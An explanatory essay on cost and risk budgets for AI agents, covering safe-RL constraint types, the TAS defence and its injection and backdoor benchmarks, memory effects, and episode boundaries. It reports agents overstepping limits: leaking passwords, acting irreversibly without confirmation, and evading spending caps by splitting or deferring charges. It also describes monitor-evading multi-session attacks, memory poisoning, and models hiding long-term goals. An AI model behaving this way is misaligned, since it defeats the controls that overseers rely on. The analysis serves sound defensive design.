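Mean            E[C] ≤ d
Chance          P(C > d) ≤ δ
Tail            CVaR_α(C) ≤ d
Completed run   P(C ≤ d) = 1
Anytime         P(c_1 + ... + c_t ≤ d at every step t) = 1
```

The standard CMDP uses the mean constraint. The chance constraint allows a share δ of runs to exceed the budget. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average cost of the worst 1 − α of runs. The completed-run and anytime constraints must hold with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) notes that such strict constraints usually increase safety and reduce reward.

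### Three policies and a budget of $25

Suppose the company runs its maintenance agent every day, with a budget of $25 per job. Under policy A, the agent pays $20 to copy old snapshots to cheap storage before deleting them, and nobody ever loses a file. Under policy B, it deletes them without copying them. This costs nothing in 99 jobs out of 100 and $2,000 in the other, when somebody needs a missing file. Policy R is like policy A, except that the storage provider takes $40 at the start and refunds $20 when the job ends.

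| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B | Policy R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at most $25 | $20, met | $20, met | $20, met |
| Overrun in at most 5% of runs | 0%, met | 1%, met | 0%, met |
| Worst 5% of runs average at most $25 | $20, met | $400, broken | $20, met |
| Every completed run at most $25 | $20, met | $2,000, broken | $20, met |
| Running total never above $25 | $20, met | $2,000, broken | $40, broken |

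The $400 comes from the worst five runs in a hundred, of which one costs $2,000 and four cost nothing.

The mean constraint limits disasters to some extent. If costs are never negative and average at most $25, no more than 1.25% of runs can cost $2,000 or more, and policy B stays just under that rate. The chance constraint counts overruns but ignores their size, so policy B would still meet it even if the bad run cost $2 million. CVaR depends on both the frequency and the size of overruns, and *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) gives this as its advantage over value-at-risk. A policy that meets the tail constraint at α = 0.95 also meets the mean constraint and goes over budget in at most 5% of runs.

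Trial runs are a poor way to tell policy A from policy B. If the company tests policy B a hundred times, there is a 37% chance that nothing goes wrong, and the agent then looks cheaper than under policy A. No number of trials can establish that every run will stay within the limit, which requires checking each action's possible cost before the agent takes it.

Policy R shows that the completed-run constraint and the anytime constraint can differ. They are the same if costs are never negative, because a total that cannot fall stays over the limit once it has passed it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) rely on this fact in *Sauté RL*. Refunds are negative costs, so they can bring the total back under the limit. Whether the temporary peak matters depends on what the cost represents. If the agent's account holds only $25, it can't pay the provider $40 and the job fails. If the cost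 represents the company's final loss, the peak does no harm. McMahan and Zhu give the example of a car whose budget is its fuel tank's capacity. Filling stations have negative costs, but the car can't use their fuel before it reaches them.

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "anytime" in another sense, to mean that the policy meets a mean constraint, with a chosen level of confidence, at every round of training. A single run of such a policy can still go over budget.

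### Why the agent must know what it has spent

Under an anytime constraint, a policy that ignores its past costs can do arbitrarily badly. McMahan and Zhu prove this even for problems with one state, two actions and two steps. Suppose the maintenance agent first runs a scan, which costs either nothing or $20 with equal probability. The agent can then buy a report for $20, which earns a reward of 10, or do nothing. The budget is again $25.

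| Constraint and information | When the agent buys | Average reward | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime, doesn't know the scan fee | Never | 0 | $20 |
| Anytime, knows the scan fee | When the scan was free | 5 | $20 |
| Mean, doesn't know the scan fee | In three runs out of four | 7.5 | $40 |

The policy under the mean constraint costs exactly $25 on average and goes over budget in 37.5% of runs. Under the anytime constraint, an agent that doesn't know the fee has to assume the highest possible one, so it never buys.

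To stay within a budget, an agent only needs to track the total it has spent so far, not each past expense. McMahan and Zhu add this total to the state and remove every action that might push it over the limit. Standard methods can then solve the result as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An agent that looks only one action ahead may still reach a state where every action would exceed the limit, unless it always has a zero-cost action such as waiting.

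Sootla and colleagues had used the same idea two years earlier. Their method, Sauté (for "safety augmented"), includes the remaining budget in each observation the policy receives. This budget starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. While it is zero or more, the agent is scored on its task as usual. Once it is negative, every step has a penalty. The penalty is infinite in theory, but most of their tests on a double pendulum used 200, and much larger values caused numerical problems.

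The double-pendulum task was designed so that doing it well raised the safety cost. Policies trained with CPO or the Lagrangian method met the budget on average by pursuing the task from some starting positions and keeping the safety cost low from others, so individual runs went well over the limit. Sauté's constraint could not be met by averaging across starting positions, and its policy had the best overall performance.

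Sootla and colleagues also tried hiding the balance from the policy while keeping the penalty. On the double pendulum, the policy then left much of its budget unspent and did worse at the task. Hiding the balance mattered less in a simpler pendulum test, because all runs started from nearly the same position and had spent similar amounts by any given step. A maintenance agent's jobs vary far more than those runs did, so it would probably need to see its balance.

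The guarantee of staying within budget applies only to an exact solution of the modified problem, so a trained policy can still exceed the budget. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté runs went over the limit. Sootla and colleagues tried a tail constraint as an approximation, but it left a significant number of such outliers. Sauté also does not prevent overruns during training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the technique.

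### How hard the best policy is to find

Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. McMahan and Zhu prove this using the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. At each step the agent takes an item or leaves it. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget. A mean constraint is easier because the agent can take an item in some runs and leave it in others, which amounts to packing a fraction of it.

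With two or more anytime constraints, such as the maintenance agent's separate limits on money, lost records and messages to outsiders, it is NP-hard in general to find any policy that satisfies them all. An agent that can always do nothing without using up any of its budgets already has such a policy, but finding a useful one remains difficult.

These results describe worst cases. If every charge is a whole number of dollars and there are no refunds, a budget of $25 allows only 26 possible running totals, so an exact method has few to track. Finely graded costs make the problem harder. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, the exact method took about a minute for a problem with 15 steps. A version that rounds the running totals, and may exceed the budget by up to 10%, took two seconds for 100 steps. Running that version with a smaller budget keeps the agent within the real one, but the reward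 may be much lower.

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, later gave an efficient method for finding nearly optimal policies that stay within budget under a single mean, completed-run or anytime constraint. Chance constraints remain hard even to approximate, which makes them the most difficult of the five to compute with.

The best achievable reward can also change abruptly with the budget or the costs. If the budget is $25 and the only useful purchase costs exactly that, the agent can make it, but raising the price by one cent reduces the reward to zero. Errors in the previous section's rough cost estimates therefore matter more under an anytime constraint than under a mean constraint, which would still let the agent make the purchase in almost every run.

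### Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a tail constraint to language-model agents that use tools. Their system, TAS, checks each action while the agent runs:

1. The agent chooses an action, such as a call to a particular tool.
2. The system samples 200 candidate outputs for that action and assigns a cost to each.
3. It takes a weighted average of roughly the highest 5% of those costs, with slightly more weight on the worst.
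4. If the result is within the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and the system deducts its cost. If not, the agent has to choose another action. After about three failed attempts, the system gives a fixed safe reply and ends the job.

The budget for a whole job is 20. The weighted average in step 3 is a spectral risk measure, a generalisation of CVaR:

```
M_σ(C) = ∫ from α to 1 of σ(u) · q(u) du
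```

Here q(u) is the cost that a share u of outcomes do not exceed, and σ is a set of weights that sum to 1 and increase towards the worst outcomes. Equal weights give CVaR. Pan and colleagues use weights proportional to e^u with α = 0.95, which would give policy B a score of $408 rather than $400.

Costs come partly from rules and partly from a language model, GPT-5 mini. The rules match words such as "search" or "delete" in a tool's name and arguments to assign a base cost of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12. They multiply this by 0.8 for a read-only action, 1.3 for a write, 1.8 for sending something over a network, or 2.2 for something irreversible. Outside recipients and personal data raise the cost further. The language model then scores the call in context, and the system combines the two scores.

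The rules alone would charge the maintenance agent more for sending an email than for deleting a snapshot. The name delete_snapshot contains one danger word, so the charge would be about 6 × 2.2 = 13.2, whether the snapshot is worthless or holds the ledgers. The name send_email contains two danger words, so the charge would be at least 12 × 1.8 = 21.6. Unless the language model corrected these charges, the agent's budget would cover deleting the ledgers but not emailing their owner to ask about them.

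The 200 samples don't supply missing facts either. They show how the model's output might vary, but a scorer with no information about whether another copy of a snapshot exists will make the same mistake on all 200.

Pan and colleagues compared TAS with eleven other defences. Most of their tests used Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks in which an attacker tries to misdirect the agent. A direct injection puts malicious instructions in the user's request, an indirect injection puts them in material the agent reads, and a backdoor is a hidden trigger for planted behaviour. The figures are attack success rates, averaged over four models.

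| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 76.89% | 63.91% | 45.15% |
| Indirect injection | 48.60% | 46.03% | 29.73% |
| Backdoor | 85.19% | 63.56% | 35.19% |

Without an attack, the agents completed 63.63% of their tasks with TAS and 61.81% with no defence, but TAS needed 2.34 times as much computation. On AgentDojo, another benchmark of this kind, TAS reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.51% to 3.93%. For GPT-5.2, it reduced the rate from an already low 6.78% to 1.36%, with almost no loss of useful work. A competing system, GuardAgent, reached 1.41% but cut the share of completed tasks from about 77% to 50%.

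Removing parts of the system gives some evidence about why it works. With GPT-5.2 under direct injection, attacks succeeded 48.40% of the time against the full system. That rate rose to 81.25% without the budget check, 77.75% when the system used an ordinary average instead of the tail, and 72.35% when it took one sample instead of 200. Removing the spectral weights raised it to 63.00%, which is hard to explain because the weights vary by only about 5% across the tail samples and so can raise the risk score by at most 2.5% compared with equal weights. Perhaps that test also changed something else.

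There are other reasons for caution. The paper's text reports a 70.25% safety improvement for indirect injection, while the averages in its results table imply 39%. The prompt for the language-model scorer has an optional field for the attacker's goal. If that field was filled in during the experiments, the scorer had information that a company defending a real agent would not have.

Pan and colleagues also tested how sensitive the system is to scoring errors by randomly changing 10% of the scores. The average success rate of direct injections barely changed, from 45.15% to 45.61%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 63.63% to 59.37%. Averaging over many samples should cancel out random errors, but it would not help with a consistent error, such as giving the ledgers the same cost as any other snapshot.

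### Checking one step at a time

Pan and colleagues state that the tail risk of the whole job's total cost must be at most 20. TAS instead checks each step before it runs, comparing the tail risk of that step alone with the remaining budget. Passing every check does not guarantee that the whole job meets the constraint.

Suppose each deletion costs nothing 99 times out of 100 and $100 otherwise, and that the budget is $25. The worst 5% of outcomes for one deletion average $20, so the check allows it. If nothing goes wrong, the charge is zero and the balance is still $25, so the check allows the next deletion too, and the agent continues until a deletion causes a loss.

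| Deletions planned | Chance of a $100 loss | Average of the worst 5% of jobs | Average of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | $20 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0% | $40 | $1.99 |
| 10 | 9.6% | $100 | $9.56 |
| 29 | 25.3% | $100 | $25.28 |

Two deletions are enough to break the job's tail constraint, and 29 also break the mean constraint. The spectral weights make no difference, since they raise each deletion's score only to $20.40. The ledger records losses but not risks, so an agent that has made 28 risky deletions without a loss has the same balance as one that has made none.

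Deducting each step's estimated tail risk, whether or not anything goes wrong, would help in this example but not always. Suppose a job can go one of two equally likely ways. In one, the remaining work costs exactly $24. In the other, it costs $120 in one run out of 100 and nothing in the rest, so the worst 5% of runs also average $24. Either way, that average is within the agent's $25 budget from that point on. But measured from the start of the job, the worst 5% consist of the 0.5% of all runs that cost $120 and another 4.5% that cost $24, so they average $33.60. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) gives an example with the same structure, in which the risk is acceptable in each later state but unacceptable from the start.

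The reason is that tails do not combine the way averages do. The average cost of a job is the average of the expected costs after each possible first step, but *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) points out that CVaR does not follow this rule. A score computed step by step can be too high as well as too low. In an example from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the worst half of the runs cost 3 on average, but assuming the worst half of outcomes at each of two steps overestimates this as 4.

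One solution is to redefine the tail as the job proceeds. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives an example in which the agent considers the worst 10% of outcomes at the start and all outcomes after its first step, which keeps its later decisions consistent with the original criterion. Doing this in general requires a model of everything that might happen in the rest of the job, but TAS looks only at the next step.

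A one-step check works if it uses the largest possible cost instead of a tail average. Wachi and colleagues prove that, when costs are never negative, a run stays within its total budget exactly when no step costs more than the balance before it. In the deletion example, this rule would forbid even the first deletion, because it might cost $100.

A less strict option is to limit the total probability of a loss. If the company accepts a 5% chance of going over budget and each deletion has a 1% chance of going wrong, the ledger can deduct 1% for every deletion, including those that go well, and the agent has to stop after five. This works because the chance that at least one deletion goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. Wachi and colleagues describe a method from control theory that uses the same inequality to limit the chance of ever entering an unsafe state. This kind of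 limit, called a chance constraint, doesn't account for the size of the loss, so the company would still need a separate limit on how much it could lose from any one deletion.

For TAS, the evidence therefore has to come from experiments rather than the budget formula. Those experiments mostly measure how many attacks succeed and how many tasks are completed. They show that TAS lowers the highest costs of individual steps, as measured by its own scorer, but they don't show that the worst 5% of jobs stay within a total of 20.

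### Whether a budget permits harm

All five constraints leave the agent free to cause some harm if d is above zero. One can turn this into an objection to budgets:

1. The cost measures harm to somebody.
2. A budget above zero accepts any policy whose cost stays within it.
3. An agent that maximises reward within its budget will cause harm whenever this earns more reward and the budget has room for it.
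4. Some harms are wrong to cause for the sake of a task, even in small amounts.
5. A budget above zero for such harms therefore accepts wrongful conduct, and training encourages it.

Premise 1 is false of budgets for tokens or computing time, so the objection doesn't apply to them. Premise 2 is true by definition.

Premise 3 describes what optimisation does. The delivery robot got the most reward by taking the dangerous route just often enough to use up its budget, and the double-pendulum policy that observed its remaining budget used more of it than the policy that didn't. In the Lagrangian method, the penalty for harm can fall to zero while the average cost is under the limit. A designer could set a minimum penalty so that the agent causes harm only for a substantial gain. That would reduce harm, but the agent would still trade harm for reward.

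Some training designs strengthen an agent's incentive to exceed its budget. McMahan and Zhu criticise methods that end an episode when the agent exceeds its budget but let it keep the reward it has already earned. The agent can gain from a final action that breaks the limit, and the resulting policy is not guaranteed to satisfy any constraint.

Premise 4 is plausible for some harms and not for others. Most companies would accept a few unnecessary emails to staff in return for a smaller storage bill. They would not accept an agent deliberately destroying records they are legally required to keep, however much it saved. For harms like this, the natural reply to the objection is to set the budget at zero, which prohibits the harm, so the agent can no longer cause slightly more of it for a larger saving.

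A zero budget also removes most of the differences between the five constraints. If costs are never negative, they can average zero only if the cost is zero in practically every run, so the mean, tail, completed-run and anytime constraints become the same. Only the chance constraint still allows violations. McMahan and Zhu treat avoiding dangerous states as a zero-budget problem in which entering such a state has a cost of 1.

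### When zero is impossible

An agent with a zero budget can do nothing useful if every useful action carries some risk of the harm. In the earlier example, each old snapshot had a 1% chance of being the only copy of something valuable, so a zero budget for lost records would forbid every deletion. Better information might reduce the risk to one in a million, but a zero budget would still forbid the deletion. Sootla and colleagues concede that a constraint with no exceptions can be too restrictive for some applications. In TAS, the lowest charge the rules can produce is 0.4, for a harmless read-only call, so a zero budget would prevent the agent from searching for a file.

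If each deletion counted against the budget at the 95% quantile of its loss, all of them would fit within a budget of zero, but only because that quantile misses a 1% risk. It makes more sense to prohibit acts that the agent can be certain to avoid. Nobody can guarantee that an agent will never lose an important file, but a system can guarantee that the agent never deletes a snapshot the finance department has marked as a record, because the system can check for the mark before sending the request. However, such a rule covers only marked snapshots, and nobody had marked the ledgers.

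Unmarked snapshots therefore need a budget above zero, and the objection still applies in a weaker form. Premise 4 is about causing harm, while this budget is for risking harm, as any human administrator does when cleaning up old files. But a single numerical limit doesn't distinguish between causing harm and risking it. A limit of two expected lost records permits 200 deletions with a 1% risk each, which a company might reasonably accept, but it also permits deleting two files that the agent knows are the only copies.

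The company could address this with two budgets. The budget for deleting files that have no other copy, according to the available records, would be zero. The budget for expected losses from all other deletions would be small but positive. But this gives the agent a reason not to check the records, because checking could turn a permitted deletion into a forbidden one. The system that enforces the budgets should therefore check the records itself before each deletion.

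## What counts as an episode for an agent with memory

A limit on total cost needs a point where the total starts and a point where it stops. The previous section took both for granted by giving each job its own total. In Safety Gym nobody had to choose them either, because four things ended together with each run:

- the agent's state, since the robot began its next run with no record of the last one, apart from what training had changed in its policy;
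- the world's state, which the simulator reset;
- the cost count, since the total went back to zero and no further cost from the old run could arrive;
- the reach of the training signal, since the algorithm scored each action only by what followed it in the same run.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, uses the term "episodic contract" for the arrangement in which an agent resets after every task. The designer then only has to check that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. An always-on agent breaks this contract because it keeps state from earlier tasks that can shape or authorise its next action, even if it doesn't run continuously. The survey counts written memories, lists of open tasks, permissions, stored passwords, triggers that start the agent unprompted, and half-finished purchases as such state. Ding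 and colleagues found more research on accumulating and retrieving this state than on revoking or repairing it.

### Six places to draw the line

Suppose the company now runs its maintenance agent every day and lets it keep notes in a file. An episode could end at any of six points, and the table shows the results of the four tests for each.

| Where the episode ends | Agent's state | World's state | Cost count | Training signal |
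|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: the agent reports that it has finished | Notes remain | Not reset | Later costs may still arrive | Often stops here |
| Session: the conversation or run closes | Context goes, notes remain | Not reset | Later costs may still arrive | Often stops here |
| Context window: the text reaches its maximum length | Some text goes, notes remain | Not reset | Would restart in the middle of a job | Usually continues |
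| Process: the harness restarts | Unsaved data goes, files remain | Not reset | Would restart after any crash | Unrelated |
| Calendar window: the clock reaches midnight | Unchanged | Not reset | Restarts on schedule | Unrelated |
| Memory store: someone deletes the notes | Notes go | Not reset | Later costs may still arrive | Unrelated |

None of the six boundaries resets the agent's environment. That requires a simulator or a sealed copy of the company's systems. Several would also let the agent renew its own budget. If the count restarted with each context window, the agent could get a new allowance by reading long files. If it restarted with the process, an agent with a shell could get one by restarting the harness. Tasks and sessions are only slightly better, because an agent or its user can divide one task into two or open a second session. The calendar is the only boundary neither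 can move, provided the clock runs somewhere the agent can't access.

Much of what an agent leaves behind is not in its notes, so deleting them does not fully separate one session from the next. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, points out that files, database rows, job queues and environment variables also carry results between sessions, often without any record of which prompt produced them.

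### What the agent's own state carries over

Measuring the effect of memory on an agent's conduct is harder than it sounds. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, as it approached collapse. The agent's safety violations piled up over time, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. They therefore held the test requests fixed and varied only the memory:

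1. Replay the first part of a long stream of harmless office work, and freeze the memory that results.
2. Give the agent a fixed set of 40 requests, without letting it save anything.
3. Run the same requests again with no memory.
4. Count a violation as memory-induced only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.
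5. Repeat the test after every 200 interactions.

The rate of memory-induced violations usually rose as the memory grew. In two simulated offices, memory designs that search widely through old material reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, while a design that keeps only recent material stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of the increase remained after the interactions were shuffled, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. In one example, the memory system combined two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000.

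Al-Tawaha and colleagues caution that one of their request sets contains only requests on which some memory design had already failed in a pilot, so its rates don't estimate how common violations are in ordinary use. A random set showed the same upward trend at lower rates. They also tested agents with access to files, a shell and passwords on 20 software tasks. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated memory raised the rate of password leaks in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's leak rate reached 0.10 on one platform and 0.30 on the other. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour.

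The average cost of a job can therefore change even if the job stays the same. A company that sets its budget by testing an agent with an empty memory tests a safer agent than the one it will be running six months later.

Memory can also extend a permission beyond the task for which the user gave it. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note afterwards. The researchers loaded such notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks and counted how often the agent took an irreversible action without first asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem. Without memory, this happened in less than 1% of runs. With the notes, it happened in 66% to 81% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6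 and 35% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on the kind of task.

Nobody attacked these agents. The notes were part of the cause, since 93% of the 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. Better notes alone would not be enough, because raw transcripts of the same chores also raised the rate, to between 10% and 60%. The test design makes a large effect more likely, because caution was right in every task and the notes loaded automatically. The results still show that a permission meant for one chore can outlast the session in which the user gave it.

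An attacker can use the same route. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes an agent that reads an outside note, saves an instruction from it as a default rule, and in a later session names the wrong payee in an otherwise correct expense summary. A spending budget would not catch this, because the amount is the same whoever receives it.

### What the world carries over

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) defines an episode as one session and groups sessions into arcs of four to six that share the same customers, orders or files. In an early session, the user mentions a fact, such as an agreed partial refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. A later session may revise the fact, and another requires the agent to use it. A program checks that the agent can find the fact only in memory. Agents without memory never succeeded on these dependent tasks, while agents with memory succeeded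 on 55% to 100% of the simplest ones.

In early trials, some agents issued the refund immediately, despite the instruction to wait. When the later session began, the refund was already in the database, so the scoring program recorded a success before the agent did anything. Mishra and Mishra responded with delta scoring, which counts a session as successful only if the required condition changes from false to true during that session. In a pilot of 9,940 sessions, 22 sessions meant to test memory started with the condition already met, and delta scoring marked them as failures.

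The same rule would only partly solve the problem for costs. It would stop the ledger from charging Tuesday's session for snapshots that Monday's session deleted. But if Monday's session sets a rule that deletes them on Tuesday, delta scoring would charge the deletion to whichever session is running at the time. The ledger therefore needs to record which session caused an effect as well as when the effect occurred.

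These tests also suggest that the agent's notes are a poor place to store its remaining budget. The budget changes after every purchase, and agents often used outdated values when a fact had changed. In the pilot, agents with a memory that looks up old text by similarity of meaning completed 35% to 70% of tasks with such a change. Even when the retrieved text included the latest value, they acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases.

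### How far the training signal reaches

While an agent is in training, the end of an episode also limits which consequences can affect its score. Researchers who study whether training could give a model hidden long-term goals distinguish two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit that the developer finds natural and rewards at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which consequences can change the model's training updates, so that training directly pushes the model to optimize for them. If training lasts six months, this period can't be longer than that, but it may be much shorter.

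A developer can't make the two coincide by calling something an episode. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a game in which an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current action and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
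| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but reduces the reward at the next step by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the training algorithm to ignore all future reward, so each step was meant to be its own episode. An agent trained this way should always defect. If it cooperates, something in the training has rewarded it for improving its own future situation.

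A plain learning algorithm almost never produced cooperation, but population-based training often did. This method trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefit at the time of selection, so selection favoured them. Larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements made cooperation more common.

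Q-learning produced cooperation without any selection among agents. This algorithm keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Averaged over both rows of the table, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −0.5. But an agent tends to repeat its last action, so its estimates mostly reflect the −0.5 for defecting twice in a row and the 0 for cooperating twice in a row. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

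Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating agents through separate copies of the environment, so that an agent's investment benefited whichever agent came next. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in the game, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent. Rotation did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. Real companies may unintentionally create a similar selection process. If the owner of the maintenance agent compares ten versions every month and keeps the one with the lowest current bill, the owner may favour a version that lowered its bill through what it did in earlier sessions.

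However, keeping the training signal short has a drawback for budgets, because it removes the agent's incentive to avoid harming later sessions along with its incentive to manipulate them. An agent that defects in the game gains half a point now but leaves the next step a full point worse off, much as a maintenance agent might postpone an expense until after its report. One compromise is to charge the agent immediately for the estimated future loss, as residual-loss charges do, so that its score in October reflects the expected loss of the ledgers in March.

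This compromise is also related to one critic's objection to the idea of an incentivized episode. Under the definition, training doesn't directly push a model to care about anything beyond the episode. But a developer could use ten-minute episodes and reward behaviour that suggests concern for the next year. Each update would then depend only on those ten minutes, but training would still push the model towards a longer-term goal. The critic prefers the term "incentivizing episode", because the episode is the source of the training pressure but doesn't limit what that pressure favours.

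The original account already allows for the possibility that short-term rewards favour long-term goals, and it uses "episode" only to cover consequences that causally affect training updates. The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. The causal definition identifies which actual costs can change an agent's score, but not which costs the trained agent will care about. A company needs to know the second to predict how the agent will treat its limits.

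A later argument addresses this question for models that pursue reward for its own sake. Such a model might seek reward only in its current episode, or for every run of the same model. When episodes interact, training tends to correct the wider goal, because a model that helps another run usually earns less in its own. This correction is weak when training keeps episodes separate, and a capable model could also hide the wider goal. The two goals are so similar that notes passed between sessions might turn one into the other after most testing is over. The argument tentatively favours the narrower goal for near-future models, but it rests more on reasoning than on experiments.

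A limit on each session would be a weak control whether the agent cares about only the current session or all of them. In the first case, it has a reason to defer costs until after the session ends, and in the second, it also has a reason to spread a plan over several sessions.

### Three ways past a daily limit

Suppose that the company allows its maintenance agent $100 a day and that the balance refills at midnight.

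In the simplest case, the agent buys $100 of storage at 23:59 and another $100 at 00:01. It has stayed within the limit on both days but spent $200 in two minutes. It can't spend more than $200 in any 24 hours, because 24 hours overlap at most two calendar days. Whether this matters depends on why the company chose $100. The timing doesn't matter if $100 is what the finance department can afford per day on average, but if the limit is meant to let someone who reads the log every morning stop a faulty agent before it loses more than $100, the possible loss has doubled.

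Suppose that at 16:55 the agent schedules an $80 copy of the archive for two o'clock the next morning. Its session closes at 17:00 with nothing spent. Under a session limit, the $80 is never counted, because no session is open when the charge arrives. Under a calendar limit, it counts toward the next day, so the next session starts with only $20. It makes more sense to count the cost against the session that scheduled the job, because the agent made the decision there. But a repeating job has no final total. A $5 nightly copy costs $1,825 a year and continues until somebody cancels it. The company could require an end date for every scheduled job and count the whole series when the agent creates it, in which case $100 would pay for 20 nights.

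In the third case, the agent is buying a storage plan that costs $180. It pays $90 today and leaves a note for tomorrow's session to finish the purchase. Each payment is within the daily limit. Nothing outside the agent is scheduled to make the second payment, so deleting the note would probably prevent it, but the company would be left with a half-paid plan.

Splitting the $180 purchase into two payments is not necessarily evasion, since an employee with a daily allowance might do the same with a manager's consent. But if the company set the $100 limit so that a person would review anything larger, using the note to split the purchase defeats the limit. A ledger organised by day or session shows two ordinary payments. To enforce the limit, it would have to group them and compare the full $180 with the limit before the first payment, as with the storage contract split into thirteen.

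### Harm that no single session shows

Monitors that judge one session at a time have a similar weakness. Azarafrooz tested this on 26 simulated attacks, each spread over many sessions, and 28 harmless scenarios. In the original version of every attack, at least one session looked like a violation on its own. For a second version, a language model reworded the suspicious sessions until a judge no longer flagged them, or gave up after six failed attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout, but the amount of text it received varied.

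| What the judge read | Original attacks detected | Reworded attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| The full record of user messages | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| A selection of up to 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

Reading the full record did not solve the problem, even though every record fitted in the model's context window. In 12 of the reworded attacks, the judge saw nothing wrong in any single session, and it caught only five of these when it read the full record. In another six, the judge objected to a session on its own but not among dozens of others that looked like authorised work. Selecting the most surprising messages helped, although that is the method the paper proposes. Azarafrooz describes the benchmark as a first approximation that used one family of models and unoptimised prompts.

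A ledger doesn't have this problem, because ten charges of $10 add up to $100 however many harmless entries lie between them. But if the cost function assigns zero to every step of a gradual leak, the leak adds nothing to the total, no matter how long the budget period is.

### Fixed windows, rolling windows and lifetime totals

A rolling window removes the problem at midnight by requiring every 24-hour period to stay within $100, whenever it starts. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) studies limits of this kind, where every overlapping window must comply and lower use later can't make up for an excess. To choose a permitted action, the agent has to know its last w − 1 actions, where w is the length of the window.

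A rolling limit therefore requires more information than the anytime constraint in the previous section, which needed only the running total. An agent that spent $100 at nine yesterday morning has the same total as one that spent $100 at eight yesterday evening, but at ten this morning only the first can spend again.

Neither kind of window limits the total over many periods. The same problem arose in Apple's use of differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to data so that little can be learned about any one person. Privacy loss adds up as a device sends more data. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that each item sent had a loss of only 1 or 2, but that the system allowed a total loss of up to 16 a day across four applications and renewed this budget daily. The permitted loss was therefore 16 times the number of days since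 the user had opted in, or 5,840 after a year. The paper called for sensible limits on the loss both per day and over the device's lifetime.

Refilling an agent's allowance makes sense if the harm goes away or the company regains the resource. Money for storage arrives with each year's budget, and a colleague who received too many emails today can probably tolerate another tomorrow. But irreplaceable records lost last month are still missing when the new month begins, so a lifetime total is more appropriate for them. The disadvantage is that the agent eventually uses up this total, and if a manager then routinely grants another, the allowance is in effect being refilled at irregular intervals.

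### Limits for a task that never ends

Reinforcement learning also has a way to avoid choosing an end point, which is to treat the agent's work as one endless run. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) gives the two usual constraints for such problems, where b is the limit:

```
Long-run average    lim (1/N) · E[ c_0 + c_1 + ... + c_(N−1) ] ≤ b
                    as N grows without end
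Discounted sum      E[ c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + ... ] ≤ b
```

If a step is one day and γ is 0.99, spending $100 every day gives a discounted sum of $10,000, so a discounted limit of $10,000 corresponds to $100 a day. The table compares what each kind of limit permits in the worst case, ignoring chance.

| Limit | Most in any 24 hours | Most in the first 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per calendar day | $200 | $36,500 |
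| $100 in every 24-hour window | $100 | $36,500 |
| Lifetime total of $36,500 | $36,500 | $36,500 |
| Discounted sum of $10,000 | No fixed maximum | About $388,000 |
| Long-run average of $100 a day | No maximum | No maximum |

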